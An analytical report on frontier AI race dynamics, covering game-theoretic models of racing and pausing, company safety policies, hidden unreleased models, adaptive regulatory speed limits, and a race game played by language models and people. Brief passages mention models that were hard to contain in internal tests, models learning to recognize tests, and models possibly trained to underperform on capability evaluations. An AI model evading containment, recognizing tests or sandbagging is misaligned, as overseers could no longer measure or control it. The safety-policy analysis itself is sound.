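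A warning restores the effective margin only if the other developers act on it too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. Such a pause removes only one company's steps from *g*.

Followers can also learn from a leader that has gone ahead safely. If all developers face the same threshold and crossing it is immediately fatal, a developer that moves up to the leader's level takes no risk of crossing, because the leader has reached that level safely. If thresholds are separate and independent, the follower learns nothing from the leader's success. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the leader has just survived a step with a 5 percent risk, a follower taking the same step has a 2.5 percent risk. This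 assumes that the follower's safeguards are as good as the leader's.

If crossing a danger threshold produces no immediate sign, the leader's record becomes informative only with time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the leader has crossed a common threshold, and that a crossing leads to catastrophe at a hazard rate of 0.5 per month. After seven weeks without a catastrophe, the median time a leader stays on top, the probability that it has crossed falls to 4.7 percent. After four months, it falls to 1.5 percent. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Their developers can therefore observe the leader's record for longer than a close rival can. A close rival will usually have chosen the size of its next step before the leader's model came out, and so without any such record to learn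 from.

### Unreleased models and the hidden frontier

These calculations need a figure for the frontier, but rivals and governments usually see only public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Sources said the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and the companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say companies should stop training new models altogether.

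Any lead that unreleased models have over public ones makes the real margin smaller than it looks. OpenAI has said that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4. At 42-fold growth a year, outsiders would not see about 2.7 doublings, or more than sixfold growth, during a six-month delay. An outsider who placed the frontier at the best public model might count on a sixfold buffer that the best unreleased model had already used up.

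Unreleased models can cause harm. Mills reports that such models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training. The company also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work.

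Some employees and researchers are debating whether companies should stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also keep other developers from seeing the leader's warning signs and its experience of operating safely. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20 percent expected a public release. One participant suggested that companies would use such a model to train cheaper ones for sale, in which case the public models would show only part of what the company could do.

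*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company's internal models can help it build its next public ones. A hidden model may therefore increase both the developer's current lead and the size of its next step, and outsiders may see neither in advance.

Even with better disclosure, the true frontier could be hard to measure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes models that a company uses for sensitive work, whether or not they are public, from models that it hasn't released. Rules that cover only models in use could miss a newly trained model that isn't in use yet, even though someone could steal it. Anthropic's 30-day rule for risk analyses also applies only to models in internal use.

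### What company policies say about competitors

Anthropic says it rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because of other developers' actions. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer study safety on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Its policy now separates what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

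Google similarly says in its April 2026 framework that some of its safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Pachocki writes that OpenAI will hold back its own scaling when necessary, but he also believes broader interventions are required.

Anthropic and Google both allow arguments based on marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to what others already impose. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Google reasons that if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

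This reasoning is strongest when developers share a threshold and a company is only catching up with the frontier. It doesn't justify going beyond the frontier, and it fails if each developer has a separate threshold. In the earlier example, a fifth developer would raise the group's risk from 18.5 to 22.6 percent, even though four others had already taken the same step. Google names other developers' models as a consideration when it judges safeguards against misuse, but not when it judges the equivalent safeguards for models that could automate AI research. This fits the distinction between shared and separate thresholds, because the dangers of automated research depend more on each model's own tendencies.

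Anthropic requires itself to explain more when it relies on marginal risk. If it finds that the industry is imposing a high absolute risk and justifies continuing partly by what others are doing, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to secure regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total.

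The company makes two commitments to delay that depend on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass its threshold for automated AI research:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If all relevant competitors have strong safeguards.** It will delay as needed until its own measures reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

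Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. The effective margin is likely to be smallest in such a race, because the others may keep advancing after one developer's warning. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to pause.

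## How rivalry changes the steps developers choose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a close race in a thought experiment from their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung is worth more money than the last, but the top rung kills everyone, whoever steps on it, and nobody knows how far up it is. The story rests on five premises, and there is an objection to each:

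- Every rung below the top pays more than the last. The gains might instead shrink as companies climb, leaving them less reason to accept the risk.
- Nobody can tell how close the top is. Tests may give some warning, at least until models learn to recognize them.
- The top rung stays where it is. Better safeguards could move it up while the climbers wait.
- One rung kills everyone at once. Some dangers may grow gradually, and a developer may be able to reverse some crossings.
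- A company that stops does not slow the others. Rivals that see it stop may prefer to stop too.

Rivalry affects only the last premise, and a climber without rivals can also be reckless. Suppose each rung doubles the climber's money, but one of the next ten, equally likely to be any of them, kills everyone. A lone climber who cares only about expected money should climb eight or nine rungs, with an 80 or 90 percent chance of killing everyone. If each rung increases the money by only 15 percent, the climber should stop after three.

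### Why firms that can see each other may stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop permanently. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Crossing an unknown threshold ends both firms' profits, and only the leader can cross it.

Like a lone developer, each firm continues scaling while its proportional gain from the next unit of capability exceeds the hazard rate. Competition increases that gain because a firm that pulls ahead also takes business from its rival.

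Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier must end up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting level. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed the rival was about to stop. While both firms keep going, this belief is wrong and makes pulling ahead look more profitable than it is, but even a firm that holds it would rather stop at the upper limit. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither goes further.

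In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a market that grows as they advance. The upper limit is

*T* = ln((*β* + *γ*/2)/*λ*₀)/*κ*

Here *β* is the market's growth rate per unit of capability, *γ* is how strongly market share depends on being ahead, *λ*₀ is the hazard rate at the start, and *κ* is how fast the hazard rate grows. This example uses *β* = 0.3, *λ*₀ = 0.2 and *κ* = 0.4, which are values from Fudenberg and Koh's figures. If being ahead makes no difference (*γ* = 0), both firms stop after 1.0 unit, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. With *γ* = 1, the lower limit is 1.9 units, with a 44 percent chance of disaster, and the upper limit is 3.5 units, with a 78 percent chance. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this case, both firms go to the upper limit.

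In this model, firms that can see each other therefore avoid an endless race, but they may stop very late. Similarly, Diekert found that several users of a reservoir can coordinate to be cautious.

The conclusion changes if the danger continues after the firms stop. A firm then continues while its proportional gain exceeds a cutoff equal to the rise in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. Suppose the discount rate is 0.05 a year and the hazard rate rises by 0.02 with each unit. If the hazard rate is already 0.05, the cutoff is 20 percent, and a firm that gains 15 percent per unit should stop. If the hazard rate is 0.15, the cutoff falls to 10 percent and the same firm should go on. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that already expects to lose its profits soon has less reason to protect them.

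### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh examine two reasons coordination might fail. Firms may doubt that a rival will ever stop, and if it does stop, they may learn of it late.

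When a rival finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind in the meantime, so each firm would rather stop second. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though the firms could still coordinate on stopping. If the delay is short, they go past the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

In the main numerical example, if time is measured in years, an endless race becomes an equilibrium only when the average delay exceeds 15 years. The hazard rate is 1 per year, which gives a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. That risk is high enough that even very late news makes stopping worthwhile.

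Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may keep going whatever happens. The next table shows what each outcome in the same example is worth to a firm, in years of its current profit.

| Outcome | News takes 24 months on average | News takes 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and this firm stops when it hears | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| This firm stops now, and the rival stops when it hears | 3.2 | 4.2 |
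| Neither firm ever stops | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| This firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose the firms have agreed to stop today, but each sees only a 10 percent chance that the other is willing to stop at all. A firm that keeps the agreement can expect 1.67 years of profit. If it instead continues until it hears that its rival has stopped, it can expect 1.60 years when that news takes 24 months to arrive, so it keeps the agreement. When the news takes 15 months, it can expect 1.70 years by continuing, so both firms wait for confirmation and neither stops.

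Still faster news solves the problem differently. Once the average delay is below about 10 months, a firm does better to stop first, without any agreement, than to race forever, because a willing rival will soon follow. At this level of trust, the firms can stop together if news takes more than about 18 months, and every equilibrium is an endless race if it takes between 10 and 18. (The analysis covers average delays of up to four years.)

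Even when news takes less than 10 months to arrive, two firms that are both willing to stop could still race forever. Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the probability of this is 59 percent if news takes six months and 20 percent if it is instant. Firms in this example will stop with little trust in each other because racing is so dangerous. Even with instant news, a firm will stop first only if it sees at least about a 5 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the hazard rate were 0.6 a year instead of 1, that minimum would rise to 13 percent.

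### When safety research can catch up

*Racing to Ruin* leaves out any benefit from waiting for better safeguards. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh represent that benefit with the advancing safety threshold described earlier. The threshold's speed, *g*, is measured as a share of the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. The two firms can slow down, pause and restart at any time. They *race* if they advance at full speed and *pace* if they stay level with the safety threshold.

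A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at rate *α*, and a rival's progress at full speed lowers it at rate *β*. Which equilibria exist depends on the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the safety threshold would be worth as much as it is under the true hazard rate, which may rise.

Lasting pacing is not an equilibrium if the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together, because the danger is too small to outweigh that growth. Racing is not an equilibrium if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. Between the two cutoffs, either racing or lasting pacing can be an equilibrium.

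If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.9 per year, for example, a firm's own progress at full speed would multiply its profit by about 2.7 a year, and a rival's equally fast progress would divide it by about 2.5.

| Speed of the safety threshold | Effective hazard below which firms only race | Effective hazard above which they only pace |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of maximum speed | 0.08 per year | 0.8 per year |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
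| 80% | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The middle range is wide here because most of what a firm gains comes at its rival's expense. In that range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader keeps racing because its payoff is 0.345 if it races throughout, and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing. Under the pacing equilibrium, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety.

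Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, and firms that care more about future profits are also more likely to pace. Pacing is harder to start when firms are already far beyond the safety threshold, because they would have to pause for a long time while still exposed to danger. Beyond a certain distance, they prefer to race. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before firms pass the threshold.

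Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm keeps a new model hidden until release, and the model affects profits and danger only from then on. The firm can speed up without its rival knowing, and by the time the rival responds, the firm has a lasting lead. Below the upper cutoff, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay before release is short enough. The next table continues the illustration with a safety threshold that moves at half speed, a discount rate of 15 percent a year and a constant hazard rate above the threshold.

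| Hazard rate above the safety threshold | Longest delay at which firms can pace |
|---|---|
| 0.07 per year | 5 months |
| 0.1 | 11.5 months |
| 0.2 | 2.6 years |
| 0.5 or more | Any |

In this version, racing remains an equilibrium whatever the length of the delay, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay by tracking unreleased models.

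This seems to conflict with the finding that faster detection can make stopping harder. Faster detection makes stopping harder when firms distrust each other and cannot restart after stopping. A firm that can restart loses less by trusting the wrong rival, so it gains less by waiting for confirmation.

### When a shared catastrophe fails to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. He considers two players, each able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. Deploying costs *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and creates value *V*, of which the player that deploys second gets a share *S*. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each player *D*, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

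leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which the player prefers. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose.

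Suppose *π* is 0.8, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the follower gets no share of the value. A player prefers to lead if the system is worth more than 12.5, but expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 37.5. If the system is worth 30, the leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −20, so each player would rather lead. Raising *D* to 1,000 raises the threshold for a net gain to 262.5, but the threshold for preferring to lead stays at 12.5.

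The argument depends on treating the rival's deployment as certain. If neither player deploys, both get zero, which is better than the −6 from leading. A player that thinks its rival will deploy with probability *a* expects −20*a* from waiting, so it should deploy only if *a* is above 30 percent. If *D* is 1,000, leading is worth −186 and waiting is worth −200*a*, which raises the cutoff to 93 percent. A catastrophe that large therefore deters players unless they are almost sure that a rival will deploy.

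Tan defends the assumption by saying his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide beforehand whether to develop AGI safely. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

A larger catastrophe can even speed up deployment if each player thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a player in the first example thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. It expects leading to reduce the loss from catastrophe by 10, which covers the entire cost of deploying, so it would rather lead even if the system were worth almost nothing. Both players can believe their own system is safer, although at least one must be wrong.

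### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates how much rivalry speeds up development. Gan models three companies going through a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

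| Arrangement | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule that binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan's common rule maximizes the companies' joint payoff without counting losses to everyone else. Development continues even with such a tiny research share because computing power doubles every six months.

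The three companies move faster when racing than under the common rule because a company that slows down alone reduces the hazard less and worsens its odds of winning the prize. At the racing speed, if all three took a month longer, the cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.083. If only one did, it would fall by about a third of that, 0.028. That company would lose about the same amount, 0.025 from worse odds of winning and 0.0025 from receiving its payoff later, so it has no reason to slow down. If all three slow down together, their odds don't change, and each gets the full 0.083 reduction while losing only the 0.0025 from a later payoff, so further delay is well worthwhile.

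More rivals make the race faster. When the number of companies rises from two to four or five, the takeoff shortens from about 28 months to under 15, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 81 percent. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. If one of three companies cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

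In theory, the companies could also reach the slow pace by publishing every capability finding immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which would benefit from the published findings too.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, then set the importance of arriving early to produce that choice. The useful result is the comparison with the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule still cuts it to 3.8 percent.

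The share of the gap that Gan attributes to the prize for speed is less robust, because it depends on the order in which he makes the changes. In the main case, removing the prize closes 91 percent of the gap if he does it first, but only 39 percent if he first makes each company count its own hazard in full. At the lower level of danger, the figures are 69 and 20 percent.

The value of delay depends heavily on how much companies learn about safety during it. If they learned nothing, the racing companies would not choose to go slower, and the common rule would not require them to.

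### Which assumptions divide the models

In all four models, firms have reason to fear catastrophe. The models differ mainly in how much one firm's restraint changes what its rival does and in whether waiting makes development safer.

| Model | What a rival does when a firm holds back | What reduces the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to Ruin* | Sees it and may stop too | Both firms stop | The race ends late, or never if trust is too low |
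| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | May also slow down, and can race again if betrayed | The safety threshold rises | Racing, pacing or either, depending on the danger |
| Tan's model | Deploys anyway | Nothing a single player can do by waiting | The size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice |
| Gan's model | Slows down only part of the way | Safety knowledge builds up | Companies race unless a rule binds them all |

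Tan's result does not contradict Fudenberg and Koh's. If a firm in *Racing to Ruin* became certain that its rival would never stop, it would race forever too. Which model applies in practice depends on how confident developers can be that others will hold back if they do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is the better guide when each developer can verify what the others are doing and start again if one cheats, while Tan's model is closer when developers expect a rival to press ahead whatever they do.

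The models also differ in which companies add risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower that races to catch up adds none, while in Gan's each company adds its own hazard, as when developers have separate thresholds. Slowing down to let others catch up is therefore harmless in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's the others' faster progress adds danger.

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Executives who also cared about their own lives or other people's would have more reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make pacing easier to support. But firms that underestimate the danger might be less careful than the models suggest.

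### What people do in threshold experiments

Laboratory games can test whether people coordinate as well as the theory allows. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran games about climate tipping points in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a loss for every member. Groups usually succeeded when they knew where the threshold was and usually failed when its location was uncertain.

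Uncertainty about a threshold can weaken the incentive to contribute, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each member of a group loses 50 if the group contributes too little. If the group needs exactly 100 units and the others have given 99, one more unit saves its contributor 50. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150, the same unit reduces the chance of loss by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.5 to the contributor, who gives up 1 to get it, so each member prefers to leave it to others. A developer that doesn't know where the danger threshold lies may likewise think that one more small step hardly matters.

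A firm in *Racing to Ruin* has a stronger reason for restraint than a player in a large-group contribution game. By stopping, the firm can lead its rival to stop, which ends the danger altogether, whereas a player who contributes one more unit has much less influence on the others.

### A race game with people and language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared language models with people in a game that is closer to an AI race. In each round, two players secretly choose between a safe move that advances them by 1.0 and an unsafe move that advances them by 1.5. The unsafe move also earns more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1.0 against a safe opponent and 2.0 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

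The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner, but not the loser, may then lose everything it has earned. The chance of this is 10, 60 or 90 percent if all the winner's moves were unsafe, and proportionally lower if only some were.

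These rules give players a strong incentive to depart slightly from safety. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe moves each get 59 points. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, it wins the whole prize unless it loses everything. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, the chance of that loss is only 10 percent, so the player can expect about 99 points. At the same risk level, two players who always choose unsafe moves can expect about 7 points each.

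Pham and colleagues ran 60 player-races with each of seven language models and compared the models with 340 people from an earlier study by Domingos and Han. The table gives the average share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
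| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, was between the other two Gemini models. The averages don't show a large difference in variety. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but over half its sequences fitted no pattern.

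People's choices depended most on what their opponent had just done. This gives some support to the idea in Fudenberg and Koh's models that firms respond to one another's restraint. The size of the risk had less effect than theory predicted. A model in which successful strategies spread predicted 98 percent unsafe play at the middle risk level and 2 percent at the highest, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference between people's choices at those two levels.

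Adding players did not have a consistent effect on the language models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. Describing its company's executive as fond of risk changed its behavior more than its position in the race did. With that description, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe moves 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place.

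It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. A model's low rate of unsafe moves may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt rather than a judgment about risk.

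The game is a poor guide to how firms would treat a shared catastrophe, because its setback affects only the winner, whereas in the ladder story everyone dies when the leader reaches the top. But the players do face the same temptation as AI companies to gain a large prize by being slightly less careful than a rival.

Firms differ from the players in other ways that could make them more or less cautious. They have boards, employees and regulators who can object, and they can talk to one another for months before a decision. But they also have investors to satisfy, often don't know what their rivals have built, and can't replay the race to learn from a disaster.

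## Rules that limit the pace or size of steps

A government could limit how fast every developer advances, so that no company has to hold back alone. But it would have to set the limit knowing less than the companies about their next models. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, finds that the best rule for a regulator in that position is a cap on how far a technology can grow in each period. The regulator raises the cap only as it learns that doing so is worth the risk.

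### How an adaptive speed limit works

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. Each period, a firm decides how far to scale up the technology, and it can never reduce the scale later. A larger scale increases the benefit if the technology is beneficial and the harm if it is harmful. The firm cares more about large gains, or less about harm, than society does, perhaps because other people suffer most of the damage.

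Scaling up shows the firm and the regulator effects that don't appear at a smaller scale, but nobody can undo it if those effects are harmful. Waiting can also reveal effects, but it postpones the benefits. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator.

The following example of the rule uses invented numbers. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and only two years matter. Each year, a good technology brings society a gain of 2 if used at small scale or 6 if used at large scale, while a bad one brings a loss of 1 or 18. Nobody can tell in the first year whether the technology is good or bad, but in the second year even small-scale use reveals it.

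A regulator in full control would start small and expand in the second year only after good news, and society would gain 3 on average. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm would start at large scale, because it expects 4.2 from doing so and 3.9 from starting small. Society would then lose 12 on average. Under a speed limit, the firm may use the technology only on a small scale in the first year, and on a large scale in the second only if the regulator has seen good news. Society then gains 3 on average, as it would with the regulator in full control. If the firm privately knew from the start whether its technology was harmful, it would never launch a harmful one, and society would gain 4.

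In general, the regulator sets the limit at the path it would choose itself using only its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society then does at least as well on average as if the regulator were in direct control, whatever the firm knows and however little of the harm it bears. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If a firm that is more eager than society still stays below the limit, its private information must be bad enough that society also gains from its restraint.

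A tax on development can leave society exposed to unlimited losses. In the worst case that Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe in *Robust Technology Regulation*, each period without bad news leaves the firm just optimistic enough to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. They call this "weak optimism" and consider it natural when harms are sudden and extreme, since the absence of a disaster makes the technology look safer. A hard cap would stop the firm however optimistic it had become.

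The regulator also doesn't have to commit to the speed limit beforehand. At every point, the cap is what the regulator would choose with its current information, so the regulator has no reason to go back on the rule. Under some other rules, a firm could speed up or slow down to influence its later terms. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that keeps the guarantee and needs no commitment.

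The guarantee applies to society's average outcome, calculated using the regulator's own beliefs, and does not limit the chance of catastrophe. A regulator that starts out overconfident will set the limit too high. The model also has only one firm and assumes that harm accumulates period by period instead of coming from a single event that ends everything.

### Whether the premises hold for AI

In their earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo defend the assumption that development is irreversible by pointing out that people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. Publishing training methods or losing model weights to theft is also irreversible, but releasing a model that its developer can still withdraw is not. When withdrawal works, learning by scaling up is less risky, so a limit that assumes irreversibility will be stricter than necessary, which is a fairly safe mistake.

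The other premise, that the regulator can observe the level of the technology, is a bigger problem for AI. The strongest models are often unreleased, so a regulator that sees only public models could let a company exceed the limit for months. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, proposes that auditors also see test results for internal models. The group warns that companies might train their models to do badly on tests of AI research ability. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on such tasks and by using AI to review the company's research.

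Regulators also need enough staff to keep up with developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, would evaluate models before release. If the center missed a deadline, the developer could release its model anyway, so the requirement would hold only for models the center had the capacity to evaluate in time. A limit on the pace of scaling with a similar exception would weaken as models improved faster, because regulators would miss more deadlines.

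Even a well-staffed regulator would measure capability with some error. If the limit allowed one doubling of effective compute every six months and tests could underestimate a model's effective compute by a factor of 1.5, a developer could be more than half a doubling over the limit without anyone knowing. The regulator could set a lower limit to allow for this, but it would need to know how large the error might be.

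### Why delay has to produce safety knowledge

A speed limit gives people time to find out whether a technology is dangerous. It can also give them time to make the technology less dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive limit is still the best rule if a harmful technology may become safe over time. The value of a delay then depends on how much progress safety researchers make during it.

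In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development adds state hazard without reducing step hazard, so it makes catastrophe more likely. In one example, a rule limits capability research to 7.7 percent of a company's compute instead of 50 percent, which stretches an 18-month takeoff to 30 months. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

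Gan considers a regulator that wants to promise two things. The first is that the hazard in any month will not exceed 0.0492 for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The second is that no capability level will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a foreign rival could catch up in about that time.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times. The shortest time in which that can happen is

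minimum months = ln(*h*/*c*) / (0.236 × *a*)

Here *h* is the final model's state hazard without safety knowledge (2.82 a month), *c* is the ceiling, and *a* is the productivity of safety research, which has a central value of 1 in the scenario. The 0.236 is how much safety knowledge a company gains each month if it does only safety research. Adding 0.69 units of safety knowledge halves the hazard, and gaining that much takes 2.9 months at the central productivity.

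The minimum is then 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30. But if productivity is below 57 percent of its central value, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no rule can satisfy both commitments. Putting more compute into safety doesn't help much, because returns diminish. In the scenario, raising safety's share of compute from the usual 5 percent to 100 percent speeds up learning only 2.7-fold.

### Learning first and then repeating the original path

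Gan proposes a rule that comes close to this limit. A company puts all its compute into safety research for the first year, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after that year the company has four times as much. It can repeat the original path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent and put the rest into safety research.

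Both promises hold under this rule if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 of its central value, a threshold Gan calls the rule's productivity bound. At that bound, the chance of catastrophe under the rule is 8 percent. At the central value, it is 2 percent under the rule and 75 percent at full speed.

This safety means customers get no service until the takeoff ends in month 30, so they lose all of the first two years' services and 13 percent of the value over five years. They lose less under other versions, but those versions need safety research to be more productive.

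| Rule | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at the central productivity | Services lost over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for a year, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide spare compute between safety and customers | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| Learn for a year, then return to the usual 5 percent for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

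Learning first works well here because the early model is fairly safe to keep, unlike its successors. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Waiting until then is too late, because the current model is already very dangerous and little scaling remains that new knowledge could make safer. If a company kept safety research at its usual share during a pause, starting the pause after month 15.9 would raise the total risk.

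An early pause loses some of its advantage if lessons from weaker models don't carry over to stronger ones. In another version of the scenario, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of the early knowledge is lost along the way. A year's pause then works best if it begins in month 9.2, leaving a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. But a regulator that waits that long may exceed its ceiling before the pause begins.

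These percentages depend on forecasters' judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent again come from the AI Futures Project, which also judged that strict risk assessment could cut the 75 percent to about 40. Gan derived the central productivity from that judgment by assuming that the improvement was equivalent to a 12-month pause, so the figures are not independent evidence that safety research would work so well. Gan also notes that other forecasters put the danger much lower. One group gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers were 5 to 10 percent. The model's case for delay depends entirely on how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

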